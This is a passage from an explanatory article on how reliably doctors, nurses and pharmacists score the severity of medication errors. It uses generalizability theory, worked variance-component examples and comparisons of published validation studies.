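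Yet kappa in that study was only 0.51. The two results are compatible because the variance components depend on how far apart the cases are, and these events ranged from mild harm to death. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. They were also rating harm that had happened, and medication events were among the types they agreed on least. Judges scoring intercepted medication errors could easily have a larger remainder.

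### Ranking errors and reading a score at face value

Researchers combine the components into two coefficients, which differ in whether a judge's harshness counts as error. Both run from 0 to 1. For a single judge, the generalizability coefficient is

case component / (case component + remainder component)

and the dependability coefficient is

case component / (case component + judge component + remainder component)

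With the illustrative scores, these come to

generalizability coefficient = 5.33 / (5.33 + 4) = 0.57

dependability coefficient = 5.33 / (5.33 + 3 + 4) = 0.43

The dependability coefficient is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, because it includes the same error plus the judge component. If several judges score each case and the hospital uses their average, both coefficients rise.

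Generalizability and dependability are the two versions of the single-judge intraclass correlation. For the five errors that included the morphine overdose, generalizability was 0.50 and dependability was 0.43. Dependability is about the same for cases A to D, but generalizability is higher because more of the disagreement there comes from some judges being consistently harsher than others, which generalizability ignores.

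Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, recommend the generalizability coefficient when the rank order matters and the dependability coefficient when the actual scores matter. Suppose a medication safety committee can investigate only the two worst of the four errors, and the same judge has scored all of them. If that judge is harsh and adds two points to every score, the same two errors stay at the top, so the generalizability coefficient is the right one.

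Now suppose the hospital investigates every error with a score of 7 or more. It would investigate cases B and D if Judge 3 did the scoring, C and D if Judge 2 did, and none if Judge 1 did. Harshness changes what the hospital does here, so the dependability coefficient is the right one. The same applies if the hospital compares its average severity with another hospital's, or with its own from a year when other people did the scoring.

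Harshness matters even for ranking if different judges score different cases. If only Judge 3 scored case B and only Judge 1 scored case C, B would get an 8 and C a 4. B would look twice as severe, although the average of all three judges is 4 for B and 6 for C. A hospital that divides its errors among several pharmacists and then ranks the errors by severity needs the dependability coefficient, because the generalizability coefficient would make the ranking look more reliable than it is.

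Like any intraclass correlation, both coefficients depend on how widely the cases differ. Bloch and Norman give the extreme example of a test on which every student gets nine out of ten. Agreement between the results is perfect, but reliability is zero because the scores do not distinguish one student from another.

The standard error of measurement avoids this problem because it leaves out the case component. It is the square root of the error variance, expressed in scale points. For one judge in the example, it is √4 = 2 points when harshness doesn't count as error and √(3 + 4) = 2.6 points when it does. If errors are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of single scores will lie within 2.6 points of the universe score. A hospital should therefore read a 6 as roughly 3 to 9, which is a very wide range on a scale of 0 to 10.

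In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) advises researchers always to report the variance components, and often to report both the standard error and the coefficient. Readers can use the components to calculate whichever coefficient suits their decision. If a paper reports only a "reliability of 0.57", readers can't tell whether differences in the judges' harshness were counted as error.

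Four cases are far too few for a real study. The usual method, which assumes normally distributed effects, gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 0.96 for the generalizability coefficient of 0.57. Another four errors from the same wards could suggest that one judge is almost enough, or that the scores don't reliably distinguish between cases at all. The estimate of variance between judges is no more certain, since it rests on only three people.

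Estimates of variance components can be imprecise in published studies too. In *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, nine physicians each examined three cases and two raters scored them. The researchers acknowledged that the standard errors of their variance components were relatively large and that more physicians, cases and raters would have reduced them.

Severity studies usually do better. Dean and Barber had 30 health professionals from four UK hospitals score 50 errors. *Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm* (2025), a University of Bath study, also had 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists score 50 errors. The Bath researchers published their anonymised data, so anyone can repeat the calculation above on real scores.

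### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every judge scores every case. The illustrative table has no gaps, so it is crossed, and this makes it possible to estimate harshness. All three judges scored the same errors, so Judge 3's higher average can't be the result of scoring worse errors.

In a nested design, each case has its own judges. For example, the pharmacist on duty might score each error on the day it is caught, so the Monday pharmacist scores Monday's errors and the Tuesday pharmacist scores Tuesday's. Judges are nested within cases if no judge scores more than one case.

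With nested judges, the judge component is inseparable from the remainder. If the duty pharmacist gives an error an 8, a colleague might have given it a 5 because the colleague is more lenient in general or because the two disagree about that drug. The scores show only the sum of the two components, which would be 3 + 4 = 7 in the illustrative example. That whole sum counts as error whether the hospital wants to rank the cases or read their scores at face value, so the coefficients for the two uses are the same.

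The hospital can use different designs for research and everyday scoring. It could run a crossed study once, with several pharmacists scoring the same 50 errors, to estimate all the components. The duty pharmacist could then score each new error, and the hospital could use the dependability coefficient from the study to judge how far to trust that score. This works only if the pharmacists and errors in the study resemble those on the wards.

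Analysis can't separate differences between cases from differences between judges when each group of judges scores only its own cases. Suppose two hospitals each have their pharmacists score the hospital's own errors, and one hospital's average is two points higher. That hospital may have more dangerous errors or harsher pharmacists. Bloch and Norman describe the same problem with examinations held at several sites, where better students can't be distinguished from more lenient examiners. Equal averages would be ambiguous too, because one hospital could have both worse errors and more lenient pharmacists. The hospitals could solve the problem by exchanging some cases, so that pharmacists from both score a common set.

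A study can combine the two designs. In one example from Bloch and Norman, reviewers audit medical charts with the same ten-item checklist, but different reviewers read different charts. The reviewers' harshness should count as error because it affects some charts and not others, but the difficulty of the items should not, because it affects all the charts equally. Neither of the standard coefficients makes this distinction, but researchers can build one that does from the variance components.

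### Scoring the same error twice

Judges can also be inconsistent with themselves, as Williams and Ashcroft found. If each judge scores a case only once, this inconsistency can't be separated from the rest of the remainder. When Judge 1 gave case A two points more than expected, the judge may have had a settled view that this kind of error is dangerous, or may have been careless that day.

Researchers ask the same judges to score cases again to find out whether an unusual score reflects a judge's settled view of a case or noise. If Judge 1 scores case A two points above expectation each time, that is a settled view, but if the excess disappears, it was noise. In the Bath study, the judges rescored ten of the 50 errors after two weeks. *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors* tested Dean and Barber's scale in Brazil, also with 30 professionals who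 scored 50 cases and rescored ten of them.

Adding a second occasion to a fully crossed study raises the number of variance components from three to seven. Besides the components for cases, judges and settled disagreements about particular cases, there are four that involve the occasion:

- All the judges may be harsher the second time.
- One judge may become harsher while the others stay the same.
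- All the judges may change their minds about the same error, for instance because a safety alert about insulin came out between the two sessions.
- One judge may change his or her mind about one error, which can't be separated from noise.

If judges score the same cases again after a day, they may remember their earlier scores and repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a year, they may have learned more about the drugs, so a changed score could be an improvement. A gap of two weeks seems reasonable, although a judge might well remember a striking case such as a tenfold morphine overdose.

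Many studies use only one occasion because it is hard to bring everyone back. The echocardiography study reported that repeating its whole set-up wasn't feasible, so its coefficients were probably biased.

### Judges from several professions

Panels often include doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Each judge belongs to one profession, so judges are nested within professions, even if every judge scores every case. The judge effect then splits into two parts:

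judge effect = profession effect + effect of the judge within the profession

If nurses as a group score errors higher than doctors, the difference is part of the profession effect, whereas one nurse scoring more harshly than other nurses is part of the judge-within-profession effect. The remainder splits in the same way. If pharmacists all scored drug interactions higher than doctors did but scored omitted doses lower, that would be an interaction between case and profession. A single pharmacist's unusual opinion of one drug interaction would stay in the remainder.

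If most of the disagreement is between professions, the mix of professions on a hospital's panel matters, because three pharmacists will agree well with one another but may not agree with three nurses. The mix matters little if most of the disagreement is between individuals. Brazilian and British researchers have therefore included profession in their analyses. Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, used the theory to examine the effects of reviewers' experience as well as their profession.

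To estimate a profession effect, researchers need several judges from each profession. With only one doctor, one nurse and one pharmacist, they can't tell whether that nurse is harsh or nurses in general are. The nine clinicians who rated the 400 events came from three professions, an average of three each, so one unusual person could still have shifted a profession's average considerably. Having 400 events doesn't solve this problem, because more events only make the estimates of the same nine people's harshness more precise.

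### Fixed and random sources

Before calculating a coefficient, researchers also have to decide how widely the result should apply. They treat a source of variance as random if the judges, occasions or other conditions in the study represent a larger group, and as fixed if the study includes all the conditions of interest.

Judges are usually treated as a random factor, because a hospital that tests three pharmacists wants to know how similar the scores would be if three other pharmacists scored the same errors. Profession is often treated as a fixed factor, because a hospital that uses only doctors, nurses and pharmacists doesn't need to generalize to physiotherapists.

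But a hospital that always uses the same pharmacist, and plans to keep using her, may only want to know whether she would rank the errors the same way next month. She is then a fixed source, and her settled opinions about particular errors count as part of what the hospital is measuring rather than as disagreement between judges.

This can change the coefficient a great deal. Suppose that rescoring the illustrative cases showed that 3 of the 4 points in the remainder component came from settled opinions and 1 from noise. With judges random, the generalizability coefficient for one judge is still 0.57. With the judge fixed, it becomes

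(5.33 + 3) / (5.33 + 3 + 1) = 0.89

The 0.89 means only that the pharmacist is consistent with herself, and another pharmacist could still rank the errors quite differently. Brennan considers it almost always preferable to treat the sources as random. This seems right for severity scores, because staff leave, and a score that depends on who held the job is not much use to anyone else.

Researchers can hold a source of variation constant without noticing. Brennan illustrates this with a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored students on five practical tasks. The variance component for students was 0.298, but the component for the interaction between students and tasks was 0.493, meaning that the students who did well on one task were often not those who did well on another. The residual component was 0.148, and the raters hardly differed in harshness.

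If researchers gave all the students one task and compared two raters, the interaction would count as a real difference between students. From these components, the reliability of one rater would be

(0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84

But if they wanted to know how well the students would do on other tasks, the interaction would count as error, and the figure would be 0.298/0.939 = 0.32. The raters are equally good in both calculations. The 0.84 reflects how well the raters agreed about each student's performance on that one task, but it is weak evidence of the student's ability in science.

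Differences in how cases are described can also be mistaken for differences in severity. One writer might describe the Oramorph error as "200 mg instead of 20 mg" and another as "a tenfold overdose of morphine", and judges might find the second more alarming. If all the judges read the same version, any effect of the wording is counted in the case component and makes the scores look more reliable. Researchers could measure the effect by writing two or more descriptions of each error and giving them to different judges.

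Grouping similar errors hides another source of variance. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* identified 203 errors in Brazil and combined similar ones to make a list of 67. Judges scored those 67, and each of the other 136 received the score of its group. This saved the judges a lot of work, but it assumes that errors in the same group are equally severe. A reliability coefficient calculated from the 67 scores would not reflect any differences in severity within a group, because nobody scored the other 136 separately.

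## How many judges to average

Once a study has estimated the variance components, a hospital can predict how reliable the average of any number of judges would be. For the 0 to 10 scale, researchers have usually concluded that three or four judges are enough. That number applies to errors that differ widely in severity. A hospital with a different set of errors or a different purpose may need many more.

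### What averaging removes

When several judges independently score the same medication error, some will score it too high and others too low. Averaging the scores partly cancels out these deviations but preserves the error's severity, which contributes equally to every score.

If each judge's remainder has a variance of 4, the sum of n independent remainders has a variance of 4n. Taking the mean divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n², leaving 4n/n² = 4/n. Averaging two judges' scores therefore halves the error variance, and averaging four judges' scores cuts it to a quarter, which halves the standard error.

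Differences in harshness shrink in the same way, because a panel of several people is less likely to be unusually harsh than one person. For a panel of n judges who all score every case, the two coefficients become

generalizability coefficient = case component / (case component + remainder component / n)

dependability coefficient = case component / (case component + (judge component + remainder component) / n)

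The illustrative scores for cases A to D gave components of 5.33 for cases, 3 for judges and 4 for the remainder. With these made-up figures, the results for one to six judges are:

| Judges | Generalizability (ranking) | Dependability (face value) | Standard error at face value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
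| 5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.1 |

The second judge raises the generalizability coefficient by 0.16, but the sixth raises it by only 0.02.

A hospital can also start from the reliability it wants and work out the number of judges. If G is the target, the first formula says that

G × (case component + remainder component / n) = case component

Moving the terms around gives

n ≥ [G / (1 − G)] × (remainder component / case component)

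For a target G of 0.80, G/(1 − G) is 4, so ranking the illustrative errors takes 4 × 4/5.33 = 3 judges. To read the scores at face value, the hospital needs six judges, because it must add the judge component to the remainder, which gives 4 × 7/5.33 = 5.25. It would also need six judges for ranking if a different panel scored each error, because some panels would be harsher than others.

Adding a second judge improves reliability more than having the same judge score everything twice. Suppose again that 3 of the 4 points in the remainder come from settled opinions and 1 from noise. Averaging two scores from one judge halves the noise but leaves the settled opinions unchanged, so the error variance falls to 3.5 and the coefficient rises from 0.57 to only 0.60. Averaging one score from each of two judges halves both sources of error and raises the coefficient to 0.73.

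### Four studies of the 0 to 10 scale

Dean and Barber recommended averaging the scores of four judges. They counted a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 or more as acceptable and analysed their 30 judges' scores with two models. The first ignored the judges' professions and used only the ten errors that judges had scored twice, so it could detect changes over time but rested on very few errors. The second used all 50 errors but ignored when they were scored, so it could not separate a judge's lasting opinion from a temporary one.

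Most of the variance came from differences between the errors. Each error needed at least four judges for a reliability coefficient above 0.8. One scoring occasion was enough, because the number of occasions did not affect reliability. This suggests that the judges disagreed mainly because they held different opinions rather than because they were careless. It is hard to reconcile with Williams and Ashcroft's finding that people gave markedly different ratings the second time, although each study repeated only about ten cases.

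*The validation of an existing method of scoring the severity of medication administration errors* (Taxis, Dean and Barber, 2002) tested the scale in Germany, with usable scores from 27 judges for 49 errors. A panel with one judge from each profession had a coefficient of 0.86, well above the target.

*Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, a Brazilian study, followed the design of the original British study and found that three judges were enough for a coefficient of 0.8. It also compared the first and second scores with a Bland-Altman analysis, which shows the size and direction of the differences between two measurements. In all three professions, the differences were spread evenly above and below their mean. This is reassuring about bias, but the differences could still be large.

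The Bath study, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, tested a new scale alongside the old one. The new scale separates likelihood from severity, which the old one combines in a single ambiguous mark. Judges divide 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers convert the percentages to a score from 0 to 10. One example on the University of Bath form is a failure to respond to very high levels of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The suggested answer is 25% minor, 50% moderate, 24.5% major and 0.5% catastrophic.

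The judges scored every error on both scales, and each scale needed at least three judges to reach a coefficient of 0.8. The new scale was therefore no more reliable, although 59% of the judges preferred it. The old scale's ambiguity may matter less than it seems to, or the judges may have formed one opinion of each error and expressed it twice. The form put the two scales one after the other for every error, so a judge who had just given an error an 8 was unlikely to then call its harm negligible. The scores from the two scales were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99), which fits either explanation. A fairer comparison would give each scale to a different group of judges.

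### What three or four judges imply about one

The number of judges a study recommends also implies a minimum reliability for a single judge. A panel's coefficient reaches 0.80 when the case component is four times the error variance of the panel score. With four judges, this requires a remainder component no larger than the case component, so a single judge's reliability must be at least 0.50. With three judges, the remainder can be at most three-quarters of the case component, which raises the minimum to 1/1.75 = 0.57. With two judges, the minimum is 1/1.5 = 0.67.

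If a study needed four judges, three were not enough, so one judge's reliability was between 0.50 and 0.57. If it needed three, one judge's reliability was between 0.57 and 0.67. These ranges apply if there is a single source of error that averages out across judges, and they do not account for any effects of profession or occasion.

| Study | Judges | Errors | Published result | Implied reliability of one judge |
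|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Barber | 30 | 50 | At least four judges for 0.8 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Taxis, Dean and Barber | 27 | 49 | 0.86 with one judge per profession | About 0.67 |
| *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors* | 30 invited | 50 | At least three judges for 0.8 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| The Bath study, each scale | 30 | 50 | At least three judges for 0.8 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

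A single-judge reliability of 0.56 leads to a recommendation of four judges, and 0.58 leads to three. Even a study in which 30 judges scored 50 errors couldn't measure reliability that precisely. If its estimate for one judge was 0.57, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.68. A hospital would need five judges at the lower end and two at the upper end. The four studies are therefore consistent with one another, and there is no good reason to think that Brazilian judges agree better than British ones.

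*Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* (Basil, Mohd Tahir and colleagues, 2024), a study of five Malaysian hospitals, also gives a coefficient of 0.859 for a panel of at least five judges. The passage cites Dean and Barber for the method but doesn't make clear whose judges produced the figure. If it describes five judges, one judge would have a reliability of 0.55, three would reach 0.79 and four 0.83. That would match Dean and Barber's conclusion that three judges were too few.

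All of these single-judge figures are higher than most of the kappas for severity, which fell between about 0.2 and 0.45. Kappa can't be compared directly with these coefficients, and the four studies used prepared lists of errors, so the higher figures don't mean that their judges were unusually good.

### Ranking or face value

Dean and Barber, the Brazilian researchers and the Bath researchers all set their target for the generalizability coefficient. In its strict sense, this coefficient supports a panel of three or four judges only for ranking errors. But researchers who later used the scale mostly treated the scores as absolute measures of severity. In *Medication Errors in Vietnamese Hospitals*, for example, a doctor, a nurse and two pharmacists scored the errors, and the researchers classed those with a mean below 3 as minor and those above 7 as severe. A harsh panel would raise more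 errors above both cutoffs, so the dependability coefficient is the relevant figure.

In the illustrative example, this difference doubles the panel from three judges to six. The real difference may be smaller. If Dean and Barber's "most of the variance" means more than half of the variance of a single score, one judge's dependability was above 0.50, and four judges would exceed 0.80 for scores taken at face value as well as for ranking. Harshness would then account for no more than about an eighth of the variance, because the remaining variance must have been large enough to make three judges too few for ranking. In the illustrative example, harshness accounts for almost a quarter.

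This is an inference from one phrase, but a researcher could check it on newer data. According to Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset for "Validity and reliability of a method"*, only bona fide researchers can access the Bath judges' scores, which they could use to calculate both coefficients. Others can download only the error descriptions and survey forms, so they can reuse the cases but can't repeat the analysis.

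### The same judges with different cases

The number of judges needed depends on the ratio of the remainder component to the case component, and the case component depends on which errors the researchers chose. The University of Bath list includes a patient who missed one dose of a blood-pressure tablet, another who received one vitamin B tablet instead of two, and the patient who received 200 units of insulin instead of 10. Almost any clinician would rank these errors correctly, and easy comparisons like these raise the reliability coefficient.

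Now suppose that a hospital sorts its errors first and sends the panel only those that look moderately serious. In the illustrative example, let the case component fall from 5.33 to 1.5 while the judges stay exactly as they were. The reliability of one judge drops from 0.57 to 0.27, and the number needed for ranking becomes

4 × 4 / 1.5 = 10.7

so the hospital needs eleven judges instead of three. To read the scores at face value, it would need 19. If it kept its panel of three, the coefficient would be 0.53.

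Removing the extreme cases leaves medication errors that are closer together in severity, so a panel of three is more likely to rank them in the wrong order even if its standard error for ranking stays at 1.15 points. In practice, the standard error may also rise. The clinicians who rated 400 harmful events agreed most about deaths, so the remaining cases could be the ones that judges find hardest to score, and eleven judges might not be enough.

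In practice, the errors in a set sometimes vary little in severity. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, a Brazilian panel of four scored errors that researchers had observed on two wards. The scores ranged from 2.6 to 7.7, with a standard deviation of only 1.2, and 82.8% of the errors fell in the moderate band. The variance was therefore about 1.44, some of which was measurement error.

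For this panel's ranking to reach 0.80, the error could be no more than a fifth of 1.44, or 0.29. With four judges, that allows a remainder component of at most 1.15, so a single judge would typically be off by only 1.1 points after adjusting for harshness. If the remainder component had been 4, as in the illustrative example, the coefficient would have been about 0.31. The researchers chose four judges because the Brazilian validation had found that three were enough. The judges may have been consistent enough to reach 0.80, but that validation doesn't prove it because it used a different list of cases.

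A set of errors can be narrower still. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, the panel scored errors from a simulation in which every patient was a 60 kg adult who needed the same dose of voriconazole, an antifungal drug. Because the drug, intended dose and patient were constant, the errors had fewer ways to differ, so it was sensible to use seven judges, more than the published minimum.

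To check validity, the researchers also asked the panel to score 15 errors from the literature with known outcomes (five minor, five moderate and five severe). A reliability coefficient calculated from those 15 would probably be high, because the researchers had selected errors from three separate levels of harm. It would be little evidence of whether the panel could rank the voriconazole errors.

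A hospital should therefore estimate the variance components from errors like those it intends to score. If that is too much work, it can at least compare the standard deviation of its own panel scores with their standard error. If the two are close, most of the apparent differences in severity are noise.

### Whether 0.8 is the right target

Dean and Barber treated a coefficient of 0.8 as the threshold for acceptable reliability, and the later studies adopted the same figure. This threshold is a convention, so a panel's ranking can still be useful at 0.79 and can still contain many mistakes at 0.81.

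One way to judge the threshold is by how often two separate panels scoring the same errors would disagree about which of two randomly chosen errors is worse. If the severities and the deviations are normally distributed, two panels with a coefficient of 0.80 will disagree about one time in five, and two single judges with a coefficient of 0.57 nearly one time in three. Raising the coefficient to 0.90 reduces disagreements to about one time in seven, but in the illustrative example this takes seven judges instead of three.

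Many of those disagreements concern errors of almost equal severity, whose order hardly matters. But a panel can also reverse the order of errors that differ more. Suppose one error has a universe score of 8 and another has a score of 6. With three of the illustrative judges, the standard error of the difference between two panel scores is 1.15 × √2 = 1.6 points, so the panel would rank the less severe error higher about one time in nine. A safety committee with time to investigate only one of the errors might accept that risk, but it might not if the ranking decided whether a nurse faced disciplinary action.

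Choosing how many judges to average is easier when reliability is expressed as a rate of mistakes. Walsh and colleagues studied ratings of actual harm from eight types of event, including falls and infections. They estimated that a single rater would have miscategorised about 5% of the reviews for severe harm. Adding a second reviewer greatly improved reliability, and with three physicians it reached 0.83. It is more useful for a hospital to ask whether it could tolerate one mistake in twenty than whether 0.83 is good.

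The target also depends on whether anyone will act on a single error's score. Many studies report only an average across hundreds of errors. With three of the illustrative judges and 50 errors, disagreements about particular errors add almost nothing to the uncertainty of the overall average, because they cancel out across 150 scores. Harshness still contributes a variance of 3/3 = 1, so the average has a standard error of one point however many errors the panel scores.

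A change of panel could therefore mislead a hospital that compares this year's average severity with last year's, even if both panels ranked their errors very reliably. Scoring more errors would not help. The hospital could use more judges or ask the new panel to rescore some of last year's errors. If the same judges score both years' errors together, without knowing which year each came from, their harshness affects both averages equally and does not bias the comparison.

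### The time it takes

Scoring takes little time for each clinician on a panel of three or four. In the Bath study, judges took a mean of 49 minutes to score 50 errors, about a minute per error, and left at most 0.7% of the data missing. They had to score every error on both scales and make five percentages add up to 100 each time, so using the older scale alone would probably have taken less time.

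The Brazilian panel used only the older scale and worked a little faster. Its two pharmacists took 40 and 52 minutes to score 67 descriptions, the physician took 48 and the nurse took 62. The judges averaged about 45 seconds per description, or three minutes of staff time for all four. A hospital that intercepts 20 errors a week would need about an hour of staff time a week for four clinicians to score them all.

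Quick scoring depends on very short descriptions of the errors, and somebody has to write them, find the judges and wait for their answers. The students at the University of Bath gave each judge a deadline and a £30 voucher. All this may well take more time and money than the scoring, but much of it is necessary whether there is one judge or four.

Time becomes a serious obstacle in large studies. Basil and colleagues had 1,288 errors to score and a panel of six: three neonatologists, a paediatrician, a clinical pharmacist and a senior nurse. At 45 seconds per error, scoring them all separately would have taken each judge about 16 hours. The researchers instead grouped errors that involved the same drug and babies with the same diagnosis and weight band. The panel scored one description for each group, and every error in the group received that score.

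Grouping errors so that judges score fewer descriptions saves far more time than dropping a judge, but adding judges cannot recover differences in severity within a group. Even so, a tired judge who rushes through a thousand separate descriptions might score less accurately than one who scores groups. Researchers could measure the accuracy lost through grouping by having the panel score a sample of the errors individually and comparing the results with the group scores.

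## Whether the judges' professions matter

A hospital that needs three judges could ask three pharmacists, or a pharmacist, a doctor and a nurse. Professions can differ in three ways that bear on this choice. Nurses might score every error higher than doctors do. Nurses and doctors might rank the errors differently, for instance if nurses considered a wrong infusion rate more severe than a drug interaction and doctors considered it less severe. Pharmacists might agree with one another more closely than nurses do.

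No single coefficient detects all three differences. If judges from every profession score every case, the effects are:

| Difference | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient | Intraclass correlation within one profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profession scores everything higher | No effect | Lowers it | No effect |
| Professions order the cases differently | Lowers it | Lowers it | Doesn't reveal it |
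| One profession agrees more closely within itself | Visible only if calculated for each profession | Visible only if calculated for each profession | Higher for that profession |

Kappa doesn't show whether two groups of judges disagree because one is harsher or because they rank the errors differently. This makes the Finnish potassium study hard to interpret. Kurttila and colleagues compared an expert panel with the original classifiers, rather than one profession with another, and found similar ratings for only 25 of 47 errors. The panel was usually harsher, which suggests a general difference in harshness. But kappa ranged from −0.12 for wrong concentrations to 0.76 for omitted medicines, so the two groups may also have disagreed about particular kinds of error. It is hard to be sure with 47 errors spread over seven kinds.

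### Doctors, nurses and pharmacists on the same errors

Dean and Barber examined profession as a possible source of variance and found that it did not affect reliability. *Reliability of clinical impact grading by healthcare professionals of common prescribing error* (Bourne, Shulman and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict this. Thirty critical care doctors, pharmacists and nurses from five UK NHS trusts graded the clinical impact of 50 prescribing errors on a five-point scale. On average, doctors graded the errors 0.25 points lower than pharmacists and 0.53 points lower than nurses, and both differences were statistically significant.

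The results are compatible because Dean and Barber's generalizability coefficient is not affected if one profession scores every error higher than another by the same amount, whereas Bourne and colleagues looked for such a difference by comparing average scores.

The shift is also fairly small. If the five grades are evenly spaced, 0.53 points equals about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Differences of this size between the three professions would add about 0.44 to the variance of a single score, compared with a total of 12.33 for the illustrative cases A to D. Thirty people grading 50 errors produce 1,500 grades, so even a small difference can be statistically significant.

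It could still change which errors pass a fixed cut-off, since an error that doctors grade at 3.2 would get about 3.7 from nurses.

A constant shift only partly explains the differences between professions in Bourne's study. The same people also graded 55 optimisation cases, in which changing the prescription would improve the patient's treatment. Doctors again gave the lowest grades, but this time pharmacists gave the highest, 0.5 points above doctors, while nurses were 0.39 above doctors. Nurses graded errors 0.28 points higher than pharmacists did, but optimisations 0.11 points lower. Pharmacists may value optimisations more because suggesting them is part of their job.

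The 0.11 could be due to chance, but the total swing of 0.39 is larger than the gap between doctors and pharmacists on errors. If a panel scored both kinds of case together, this difference in ordering would lower its generalizability coefficient. Dean and Barber used only medication errors, so their study could not have detected the difference.

Williams and Ashcroft found a gap between nurses' and doctors' scores in 2009. Ten doctors, ten nurses, ten pharmacists and ten pharmacy technicians at a teaching hospital in North West England rated nine scenarios on the severity scale of the National Reporting and Learning System, which collected incident reports in England and Wales. The mean scores were 19.4 for both doctors and pharmacists, 23.6 for nurses and 25 for technicians.

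These means are probably totals over the nine scenarios. If so, nurses rated each scenario about 0.47 points higher than doctors, which is close to the 0.53 in Bourne's study. The pharmacists matched the doctors instead of scoring above them, but a study with ten people per group could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a point.

Individual judges' ratings changed between the two occasions, but this is unlikely to explain why nurses gave higher scores. If some ratings rose and others fell, the changes would mostly cancel out in a group's average. They still make the averages of such small groups less certain.

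Williams and Ashcroft also asked participants how likely they would be to report each error if they witnessed it. Pharmacists and nurses scored 36.3 and 36.2, while doctors scored 27.9. Pharmacists had rated the errors no more severely than doctors had, so perceived severity can't explain why pharmacists were more willing to report them. A panel that relies on reports may therefore receive fewer of the errors that only doctors see, whatever its judges' professions.

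A later survey found a different order. In a University of Nottingham dissertation, *Professionals’ Perceptions of Harm Arising from Medication Safety Incidents*, Thompson (2022) asked 89 health professionals to assess the actual and potential harm in five scenarios. Doctors gave the highest total scores for both. Pharmacists gave the lowest for actual harm, and pharmacy technicians gave the lowest for potential harm, although technicians had given the highest scores in 2009. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

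In one scenario, about a drug administration error, the groups did differ significantly on potential harm (p = 0.028), mainly because the technicians disagreed with most of the others. But five scenarios and two kinds of harm allow ten such comparisons. If Thompson made all ten and they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about a quarter of the time.

Five or nine scenarios are too few to settle which profession is harsher. If nurses are stricter about administration errors and doctors about prescribing errors, the group that looks harsher will depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote. The samples also differed, since Bourne's participants all worked in critical care, Williams and Ashcroft's all worked in one hospital, and only 11 of Thompson's 89 were doctors. A hospital would do better to have its own staff score a common set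 of errors and measure the gap than to subtract half a point from its nurses' scores because of these studies.

Thompson also found that people within a profession varied less on potential harm than on actual harm, the opposite of what the kappas for the Folli scale suggested. Thompson's explanation is that people find potential harm easier to assess because they imagine the worst case. But if everyone imagines the worst outcome of every error, the scores will bunch near the top of the scale. That would reduce the variation between judges, but it would also make the scores less useful for distinguishing one error from another.

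### How closely each profession agrees with itself

Bourne and colleagues also calculated an intraclass correlation within each profession. It was 0.89 among pharmacists, 0.83 among doctors and 0.74 among nurses for errors, and 0.88, 0.79 and 0.43 for optimisation cases. In the abstract, they call the agreement "excellent" for pharmacists and doctors and "fair to good" for nurses, but do not specify whether the correlations are for one judge's scores or the average of the whole group.

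The difference is large. If R is the reliability of an average of n judges, the reliability of one judge is

R / (n − (n − 1) × R)

Suppose that each profession supplied ten of the 30 participants and that the published figures describe averages of ten. One pharmacist's reliability for errors would then be 0.89/(10 − 9 × 0.89) = 0.45. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

| Profession | Errors: published figure | Errors: one judge, if it is an average of ten | Optimisations: published figure | Optimisations: one judge, if it is an average of ten |
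|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Doctors | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Nurses | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

If the published figures describe one judge, a single pharmacist or doctor would exceed the usual reliability target of 0.80 for errors, and two nurses would be enough. If they describe the average of ten judges, a hospital would need five pharmacists, nine doctors or 15 nurses.

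These coefficients are probably for averaged scores. The four studies of the 0 to 10 scale implied a reliability of about 0.50 to 0.67 for one judge, so 0.89 would be extraordinarily high for a single judge. Bourne's cases were also common ones from a single specialty, and the most frequent grade was moderate or higher for 76% of them. A high correlation is usually harder to reach when cases are this similar. Pharmacists agreed best whether the coefficients describe averaged scores or single judges, but "excellent" agreement among ten people would be a poor reason to rely on one.

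Other studies show that members of the same profession can disagree widely. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) tested how well nurses applied a set of American harm definitions and found relatively poor reliability. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 135 nurses rated a drug given by the wrong route as mild harm and 74 rated it as moderate. They disagreed more about a mislabelled specimen, which 110 considered moderate harm and 103 considered a sentinel event, the term for the gravest incidents. Neither result shows that nurses agree less than other professions would on the same cases.

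Doctors can differ just as much from one another. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians judge whether medical care had caused the poor outcomes in 319 case reports. The physicians' individual median ratings ranged from 1 to 5. They judged cause rather than severity, but the range suggests that replacing one doctor with another could change a panel's scores more than replacing a doctor with a nurse.

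### Pharmacists, physicians and experience

Walsh and colleagues did a generalizability study of 400 harmful events of eight types. They chose three clinicians from each of the three professions, one at each of three levels of experience. All nine had standard training.

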